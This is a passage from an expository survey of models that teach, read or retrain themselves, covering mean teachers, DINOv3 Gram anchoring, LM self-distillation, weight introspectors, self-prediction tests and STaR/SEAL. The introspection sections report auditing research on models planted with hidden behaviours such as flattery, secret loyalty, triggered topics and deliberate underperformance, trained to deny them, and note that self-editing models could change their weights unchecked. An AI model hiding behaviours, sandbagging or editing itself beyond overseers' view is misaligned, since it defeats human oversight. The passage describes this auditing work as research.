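### A running average as the teacher

Born-again training requires a second full run. The mean teacher, which Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) introduced in *Mean teachers are better role models*, is available during the first. Its weights are a running average of the student's:

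θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Here θₜ stands for the student's weights after step t and θ′ₜ for the teacher's. Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training and later raised it to 0.999, which gives the average a longer memory. A shorter memory is better at first because the early weights are poor and the teacher should drop them quickly.

In the earlier example, the student's weight went from 2.6 to 1.5, 2.2 and then 1.7, around a best value of 2. If the teacher's weight also starts at 2.6 and α is 0.5, its next three values are 2.05, 2.13 and 1.91. Each is closer to 2 than the student's value at the same step, although the teacher itself is not trained.

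The method suits datasets with few labels. The student learns the right answers for the labelled images, and it also learns to match the teacher's predictions for all images, with each network given a differently distorted copy. Tarvainen and Valpola used 73,257 photographs of house numbers, only 250 of them labelled. The error was 27.77% when the network trained on the labelled images alone, 9.69% when it also had to match its own current predictions, and 4.35% when it had to match the averaged teacher's instead. They tested all three versions with averaged weights, so the last improvement comes from learning from the averaged teacher and not just from averaging the weights at test time. When every image was labelled, both kinds of matching gave an error of 2.50%.

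Without labels, a teacher and student can always agree by giving the same output for every image. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) found in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* that a mean teacher without labels does collapse in this way. Their method, BYOL, avoids the collapse by adding a small network, on the student's side only, to predict the averaged teacher's features. A simple classifier trained on BYOL's features reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

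In the experiment that led Grill and colleagues to BYOL, the teacher was a network with random weights that never changed. Its features gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while a student trained to predict those features reached 18.8%. The useful information probably came mostly from the task, in which the student had to predict the teacher's features for the same image under a different crop and different colours. This favours features that stay stable under such changes. People had chosen these distortions because they usually leave the content of a picture the same.

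*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, in which the teacher and student have the same design. The student sees both small and large crops, while the teacher sees only large ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs and then sharpens them. Unlike in the born-again method, the averaged teacher was better than the student throughout training. Training failed when Caron and colleagues copied the student's latest weights into the teacher at each step, but it worked surprisingly well when they kept the teacher fixed for a whole epoch.

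### Why patch features decay

A much larger successor to DINO had a training problem that averaging recent weights could not fix. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision Transformer with 6.7 billion weights on about 1.7 billion curated images and some smaller datasets. The network divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 square patches and computes a feature vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image, called the class token. Classification can use the class token, but dense tasks need the patch features because they require an answer for every part of the image, such as which object it belongs to or how far away it is.

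Classification kept improving over a million training steps, but segmentation, the task of outlining objects, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch was similar mainly to patches that belonged with it, but by 600,000 steps it was also similar to many unrelated ones.

The training objective combines an image-level loss with a patch-level loss, which trains the student to reconstruct the teacher's features for individual patches. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the image-level loss gradually dominates. The patch features become more like the class token and contain less information about their own location. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, for example, the grass patches might take on more of the features of "a picture of a dog". This doesn't harm classification, but it blurs the boundary between dog and grass. An averaged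 teacher degrades in the same way a little later than the student, so the student's target has to come from a version of the model saved before the degradation began.

### Gram anchoring

The obvious remedy would be to make the student copy the old checkpoint's patch features. That would also hold back everything the model has learned since. Furlanello and colleagues had found that adding a penalty for differences in activations gave slightly worse results than matching outputs alone. Siméoni and colleagues match the similarities between patches instead:

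1. The student processes an image, and the program scales each patch's feature vector to length 1.
2. It multiplies every pair of vectors together, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. These numbers form the Gram matrix, with one row and one column per patch.
3. The earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher, processes the same image, and the program computes its matrix in the same way.
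4. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices.

With the scaled patch features as the rows of X, S for the student and G for the Gram teacher, this is

L-Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Suppose an image has just two patches, one of dog and one of grass, and each feature vector has two entries. The numbers could be:

| Model | Dog patch | Grass patch | Similarity | Gram loss |
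|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | – |
| Student after long training | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Student after repair | (0, 1) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 0 |

The earlier checkpoint's matrix has the rows (1, 0.28) and (0.28, 1), and the decayed student's has (1, 0.96) and (0.96, 1). The two off-diagonal entries each differ by 0.68, so the loss is 2 × 0.68² = 0.92. After the repair the loss is zero, although both vectors are far from the checkpoint's. A loss on the features themselves would be 4. Gram anchoring restores the contrast between dog and grass but lets the student represent them differently.

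Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after the first million steps, mainly to save computation, and it still repaired badly degraded features. Performance on dense tasks improved within 10,000 steps. They replaced the Gram teacher with the current averaged teacher every 10,000 steps, so the old checkpoint acts directly as the teacher only at the start. This presumably works because the averaged teacher has been recovering by then.

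In another version, the Gram teacher processes the image at twice the normal resolution, and the program then shrinks the teacher's feature map to the student's size, which smooths out odd patches. The table compares the versions. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

| Gram teacher at the start | Its image size | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYU) |
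|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | Normal | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000 | Double | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000 | Double | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Anchoring to the earlier checkpoint raised the segmentation score by 3.3 points with images at normal size and by 5.4 points with larger images. The depth error fell by about 8%, and the classification score fell by 0.2 points. Checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 gave worse results because its patch features had already decayed. The method therefore requires a saved checkpoint from the right period, which is older than any that ordinary training needs.

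The finished DINOv3 scored 55.9 on the same segmentation test, compared with 49.5 for its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3 is also about six times larger and was trained on more data, so the ablation is better evidence that anchoring helps.

Others have since adopted the technique. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumours, trains for another 20,000 steps after its first stage, with a frozen checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that results depend on the model and the anchor. It compares standard anchoring with a variant that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In a mid-sized vision Transformer, the DINO variant made it much easier to match points between two views of a scene. In a larger one, it had no consistent effect on this task, but the deep layers kept more information about how patches look. The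 loss compares patches only within one view, so it does not directly require features to agree across views.

### A language model with the answer in its prompt

Language models can be their own teachers in another way, because a model often does better when its prompt contains a worked example. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train a model to do as well without the example. For each question:

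1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer. At each point in the student's answer, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's.

The method is on-policy, meaning the student trains on text it generated. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the expert's text, so the model is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. Unlike a born-again teacher, the teacher in this method has new information in the form of the expert's answer.

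On a tool-use task, the untrained model solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. With an example, its probabilities stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues expected a teacher this close to the original to cause less forgetting. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills separately and measured its average score on six tests of older abilities.

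| Skill | Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | New skill | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| | Older abilities | 65.5% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | New skill | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| | Older abilities | 65.5% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | New skill | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| | Older abilities | 65.5% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

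Self-distillation was better on both counts every time, but it still caused some forgetting that the averages don't show. After the science training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it largely kept the earlier ones.

Self-distillation also taught the model new facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025. It got 89% of answers fully right, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 80%.

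Averaging the weights matters for the same reason as in DINO. Training became unstable when the teacher used the student's current weights, because small random changes fed back into training. Keeping the original model as the teacher throughout made training stable, but the results were worse because the teacher did not improve along with the student.

The method depends on how well a model learns from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Students also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that has a text in its prompt, even though they have none. Leaving the first few tokens out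 of the loss mostly prevents this.

### Learning from a wrong answer

The student's results depend heavily on what the teacher sees. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared giving the teacher a full solution with giving it a step-by-step critique of the student's own attempt, written by a separate model. The critique led to scores 5.27 points higher than the full solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the reasoning went wrong. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that a teacher with extra guidance may disagree with valid steps, so its method starts distilling only at the first error.

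*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes TAPO, a method that has a model correct its own wrong answers instead of matching probabilities. The model attempts each maths problem eight times. If at least two answers are right and at least four are wrong, it receives a wrong attempt next to a right one. It then writes a new solution, repeating the wrong attempt up to the first error, noting the mistake and continuing correctly. The model trains on these solutions along with its ordinary attempts.

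TAPO scores attempts and corrections in separate groups. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three of eight attempts are right, each wrong one scores −0.77. Adding four successful corrections to the same group would lower that to −1.18. Wrong attempts tend to be long, so the harsher penalty would push the model towards short answers and make it explore less.

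Huang and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-weight model to write such corrections, then trained it further with each of three methods for the same number of steps. The table gives the share of correct answers on three maths competitions.

| Competition | GRPO | Self-distillation with the right solution | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.9% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.9% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
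| HMMT 2025 | 28.8% | 24.2% | 31.5% |

TAPO was clearly ahead only on AIME 2024. Each AIME has 30 problems, and the averages cover repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training runs. Without the preparatory training, TAPO led GRPO by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 0.8 and 2.3 points on the other two tests. The preparation seems necessary because a model that is bad at writing corrections produces poor training material for itself. All three tests are maths competitions, so these scores, unlike the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, don't show which other skills the model kept.

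## Models trained to read and describe models

A checkpoint must process inputs to teach a later model, but another line of research trains models directly on other models' weights, much as image networks are trained on photographs. The first of these models predicted a single number, such as a network's accuracy. Newer ones describe in words what a model has learned, and researchers have also trained language models to describe themselves.

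### Weights as a kind of data

Researchers call a collection of networks trained for this purpose a model zoo. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used one with 120,000 image networks, trained on four datasets. A predictor that received only simple statistics of the weights accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. Such predictors could also rank networks trained on an unseen dataset by accuracy. The predictors may partly be detecting good training settings, because networks in a zoo usually differ in their settings, and settings such as weight decay clearly affect the size of the weights.

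Any system that reads weights must handle the arbitrary order of the neurons in a layer. NiNo does this by representing the neurons as a graph. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes other methods, such as layers whose outputs change order in the same way as the neurons.

SANE, from *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024), learns its own summary of a network instead of using statistics that people chose. It cuts the weights into short pieces. One transformer turns each piece into a vector, and a second learns to reconstruct the weights from those vectors. A further loss encourages similar vectors for altered copies of the same network, such as copies with reordered neurons or added noise (*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, 2025). Earlier encoders had to take in the whole network at once, which *Hyper-Representations* (2024) gives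 as one reason they did not scale.

### Putting a weight change into words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, wanted a plain-language description of what fine-tuning had done to a model. They did not feed the weights to a separate network. They added a small component, the introspector, to the changed model itself:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each in a known way. In the main test, each copy learned to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code.
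2. Attach the introspector, a set of extra weights, to one of the copies and ask what topic it was trained on.
3. Adjust the introspector, and nothing else, to make the right answer more likely. Repeat with other copies.
4. Attach the finished introspector to copies it has never been trained on.

Let M be the original weights, Δᵢ the change in copy i, A the introspector and yᵢ the right description. The loss is

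L(A) = −average over i of log P(yᵢ | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

The changes and the introspector both use LoRA, a technique that writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At its smallest, a change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so producing thousands of copies is practical.

Goel and colleagues used 4,660 copies for training and 100 copies with other topics for testing. In a second task, each copy had learned to write news stories about one event, and the introspector had to produce a headline that did not appear in any of the stories. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

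| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Introspector trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Introspector trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without an introspector | 1.21 | 1.00 |

General knowledge cannot explain the high scores, because every copy gets the same question, and a basketball copy and a Harry Potter copy differ only in their weights. But each introspector failed on the other task, so neither had learned to read weight changes in general.

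The introspector also failed when Goel and colleagues trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got none of 100 codes right on any of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a topic is easier because the introspector only needs to set off some version of the hidden behaviour, whereas finding the code means working backwards from the behaviour to its trigger. If so, the introspector may work more by making the model output its topic than by reading the weights.

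### Too few models to learn from

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got the method to work on a much wider range of behaviours. They used a model with 70 billion weights, more varied training copies, and a second training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. Model size had the largest effect. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion.

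The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a government, and were trained to deny them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the introspector, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best older tool for looking inside the model.

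The introspector sometimes raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable AuditBench models that did not, which makes such a report about a single suspicious model hard to interpret. The introspector also did worse on habits that its base model had from the start. For two hidden behaviours, it gave correct reports in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added the behaviour after the introspector was trained, but in 8% and 10% when the behaviour was present throughout.

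In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (November 2026) trained an introspector on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models. It memorised them within about 300 steps, after seeing each model around 18 times. From then on, its reports on AuditBench models got slightly worse.

Their remedy is to create new training cases by averaging weights:

new model = λ × model A + (1 − λ) × model B

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point can usually be blended, and the blend shows some of both behaviours. Suppose model A brings up tidal pools in every conversation and model B adds errors when asked to fix spelling. The introspector then has to report both habits for the blend. The 520 models form 134,940 pairs, each of which can be mixed in any proportion without further fine-tuning.

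When blends made up 75% of the training cases, the introspector kept improving, and its share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. This implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%, so about four in five answers still missed the hidden behaviour. The 59% above is higher because the agent could ask many questions and make ten guesses. Adding random noise to the weights did not help, and randomly scaling the weight changes stopped the late decline but did not raise the best score. The gain therefore seems to come from mixing behaviours and not just from varying the inputs.

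Blending cannot produce a behaviour that neither parent has. On the hardest quarter of AuditBench, where the ordinary introspector barely did better than using no introspector, the gain was only 0.36 points. Boëlle and colleagues also report better scores on 90 models fine-tuned for everyday language tasks, but the descriptions of those tasks had all appeared in training, so the introspector had to recognise familiar tasks rather than describe new ones.

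### A model that predicts its own answers

Language models can also answer questions about themselves without an introspector, but their answers are hard to assess. These models are trained on a lot of text about language models, so a model that says it tends to flatter users may be right only because most such models do. A test can show that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, only if it rules out this kind of guess.

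Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared two models in *Looking Inward*. They recorded how the first model, M1, completed many short prompts, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about its own completions. For example, if M1 would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to a question about the completion's second character is "u". They fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same record of M1's behaviour. If the record contained everything useful for predicting M1, M2 should have predicted M1's behaviour about as well as M1 did.

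| Model whose answers were predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage held in both directions, so it cannot come from one model being more capable. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict itself. Where its answers had changed, it predicted the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

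Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 simulates itself, working out internally how it would continue the prompt and then reading off the second character. M2 cannot do this for M1, because running the same prompt would produce its own continuation. M1 would then have real but modest access to something outsiders lack, since it would only be adding one step to its usual calculation. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict details of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Before fine-tuning, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

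Later tests have mostly been less favourable:

- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than its general similarity to other models would predict.
- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their text is. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did no better on themselves than on other models.
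- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the two-model design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about how a change in the prompt would affect the answer. The outsider did as well as the model itself.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used a stricter comparison, with predictions based on how other models behave. Across twelve models and nine benchmarks, it found that what models report about themselves is generic.

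The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair, but the results may be compatible. Temperature, for instance, is applied only after the network has finished its calculation, so simulating an answer would not reveal it. Size could also matter, since Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) used random labels, which no outsider could guess, so that general knowledge would not help a model predict its own answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with these labels. The model then learned to predict the first word of its reply without any training on such questions. However, it could choose only among the 50 labels it had been trained to produce, and it may have given the label it associated with the prompt, whatever the question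 was.

### Explanations that outgrow their training targets

The most interesting evidence since Binder and colleagues concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and fine-tuned it to report how its answer would change without the hint. The target reports were based on the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed throughout training, even though the model's behaviour shifted a little, as it does with any fine-tuning.

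Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training target is then "changes from A to B". If the fine-tuned model answers B either way, that target is out of date. A model that had only memorised its targets would still report a change, but the fine-tuned models tended to describe their current behaviour. When the old and new behaviour required different reports, the models' reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals.

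This happened only when a second term in the loss kept the model's behaviour close to the original:

loss = explanation loss + λ × divergence from the original model's answers

Without it, the reports matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues then generated fresh targets at every step and deliberately made some of them wrong. Reports followed the model's own behaviour when at least 70% of the targets agreed with it, but not when 60% or fewer did. The researchers propose that training teaches the model to report on its answer by reusing the calculation that produces the answer. This works only while the answer usually matches the target.

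Evidence from inside the network supports this account. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question into another at many places in the network and measured how much each swap changed the answer and the report. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term.

General knowledge is a poor explanation here, because the model contradicted the reports it was trained to give. Guo and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was more typical and thus easier for anyone to guess. They then taught the model to answer nonsense questions about invented creatures and objects, without any explanations. It described its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time, while a model without the nonsense training predicted that behaviour only at chance.

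The training targets can come from a different model. When all the targets were reports from Llama-3.1-8B, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, trained and tested each model on only one kind of question, so it is unclear how far the effect extends.

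### Inserting a concept

Self-prediction and explanation tests compare a model's reports with its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 to compare reports with activations, which the researchers could change directly. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. The next step was to add the vector to the activations in one layer during an unrelated conversation:

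new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Researchers told the model in the prompt that they might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the inserted word and also identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Versions with less training in harmlessness and honesty sometimes gave many false alarms, and models fresh from pretraining never succeeded more often than they gave false alarms.

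Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, and random vectors worked less well, even when they were larger. The models could also repeat a sentence word for word while naming a concept inserted over it, so they were not just mistaking the concept for part of the text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that even with these controls, the model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that the change was internal. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often classed these trials as inserted thoughts too. When the models could also choose "manipulated prompt" as an answer, Llama performed near chance and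 Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

A detector of unusual states would explain why a model answers yes when a concept's vector has been inserted, but not how it names the concept. However, the vector also makes the model more likely to say the concept's name, so a model that has answered yes may name the concept correctly without having identified it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that open models do detect an insertion without identifying what was inserted. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because outsiders cannot access its activations, so their results weaken Lindsey's interpretation but don't refute it.

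In some studies, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A re-examination of these studies found that the tests did not require access to internal states. In one, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 had to classify how strongly they held a belief, and got 46% and 48% right. A simple classifier that received only the names in the question, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% and 57%.

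Models can learn this ability even if they lack it by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as high as 95.5%, with 71.2% of new concepts correctly named and no false alarms. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report low-level internal signals and traces the reports to those signals. It does not establish whether models have privileged access before such training.

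### Where the reading feeds back into training

Of these systems, only those that read weights as data have so far helped anyone train a better model. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* used SANE encodings to decide which runs to stop. The encodings gave the best forecasts of final accuracy, but simple weight statistics gave better forecasts five epochs ahead. Other systems generate new weights, but *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) found that these closely resemble the checkpoints the systems were trained on.

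Training makes the reports of introspectors and self-reporting models more accurate, but none of these studies used the reports to improve the model's other abilities. Guo and colleagues' method even depends on keeping the model's behaviour nearly constant. They suggest using the reports to watch for unwanted changes during later training, such as more flattery, but people would have to act on the reports.

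Boëlle and colleagues mention recent work in which language models inspect and edit the weights of neural networks, as the 1993 network was meant to do with its own. They think this could lead to models that improve themselves, but they also see it as a serious risk, because such edits would leave no training data to check. An introspector that described the edited weights could then be one of the few ways to find out what had changed.

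## Language models trained on their own outputs

A model's answers are easier to feed back into training than its weights or its reports about itself, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. In the basic cycle, a model generates answers, the training program keeps those that pass a check and trains on them, and the resulting model repeats the process.

### Learning to reason from an answer key

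Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this cycle to teach a language model to reason in writing. They had large sets of questions with answers, but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, works as follows:

1. The model sees the worked examples and a new question, then writes its own reasoning and an answer.
2. The program compares the answer with the answer key and discards the attempt if it is wrong.
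3. For each failed question, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint. If the new reasoning leads to that answer, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The program fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything it has kept.
5. The new model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model gets no training signal from questions it can't solve, so progress eventually stops. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each. GPT-J has 6 billion weights.

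| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 73.0% |

The STaR scores slightly overstate the method's performance because Zelikman and colleagues report the best result of each run, but the gain of 12.5 points over training on answers alone is too large to explain that way. On grade-school maths problems, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference. The method needs a model that can already solve some of the questions. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic.

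### What the answer key lets through

STaR keeps a model's reasoning for training if the final answer is correct, without checking the reasoning itself. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest. With five options per question, it guesses correctly on another 12% of questions, so 23% of the kept reasoning is unsound. With two options, the share rises to 43%. It is close to zero on long sums, where a guess is almost never right.

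Sampling more attempts lets more bad reasoning into the training data. If the model gets ten tries at each five-option question and the program keeps any correct answer, guessing works on 89% of the questions that the model can't reason through, and bad reasoning makes up 57% of the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly produced worse models than using no hints. In arithmetic, the written working drifted into nonsense.

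Training only on successes can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this often happens with STaR. Presumably, this is because the model never trains on an example of being wrong. V-STaR, one of many successors that *RL-STaR* (2024) lists, uses the failed attempts as well, training a second model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V-STaR achieves gains of 4% to 17% on common maths and programming tests.

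### A model that writes its own training data

In STaR, people decide what the training data look like and how to train on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, handed part of this job to the model. Their system, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", which may contain training text, training settings, or both. In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. There are two loops:

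inner loop: θ′ = the weights θ after fine-tuning on the self-edit e

outer loop: choose the θ whose self-edits give the highest average score r(θ′)

The score r is the updated model's accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without seeing the passage. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The program tries each one three times from different random seeds, keeps the best self-edit per passage, and fine-tunes the model to write more self-edits like it. The program discards the trial updates and keeps only this fine-tuning, which trains the model to write more useful training data for itself.

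Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows the model's accuracy on passages the outer loop had not used, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
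| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Rewriting the passage helped a lot, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points when the model trained on a single passage, but only 2.8 when it trained on 200. Asking for longer self-edits also helped, and the outer loop added a similar amount on top of that.

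In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights generated self-edits to prepare for abstract puzzles from the ARC collection. Each self-edit only selected options from a menu, such as whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, and set the learning rate and number of epochs. After the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits produced a model that solved its puzzle, compared with 8 of 40 before. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues chose because a model trained with settings people already knew to be good could solve them all.

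The outer loop takes a lot of compute because every score requires a small training run. One round on the passages took 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

### The hundredth passage

SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so it does not penalize an update for erasing knowledge of earlier passages. When Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the sequence to 100 passages and trained a model to choose which of its own layers to update, with a reward that subtracts any loss of earlier knowledge.

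| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Model chooses layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Model chooses layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty helps, but a fixed rule of updating the last ten layers retains nearly as much. After 100 passages, every method ended below the 28.2% that the model scored on the same questions without any updates.

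A model's own outputs may also help reduce forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny transformer that learned four tasks in sequence. Mixing in examples that the model had generated for the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting. In more realistic tests, such examples only reduced it.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation uses gradient descent to move the benefit of an example in the prompt into the weights. In *BaseRSI* (November 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues did this without gradients for the benefit of instructions and of a closer view of an image, and tried to repeat the process in cycles. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, examines its own mistakes on questions about images and proposes additions to its prompts and tools. If an addition raises accuracy on separate questions, the program writes that addition's effect into the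 weights.

Over eight cycles the model proposed 269 additions, of which two passed and went into the weights. The table shows the scores after each of these two. The development questions came from the first five benchmarks, and the process did not use the other five.

| Version | Five familiar benchmarks | Five new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.4% | 64.5% |
| After cycle 1, a finer view of the image | 68.0% | 68.8% |
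| After cycle 2, a procedure for counting | 72.1% | 70.7% |

The first edit makes the network divide an image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16. The model therefore reads more patches per image, and each answer takes more computation. Enlarging the images without changing the weights raised the score on the new benchmarks to 67.2%, so more than half of the first gain on those benchmarks comes from extra resolution.

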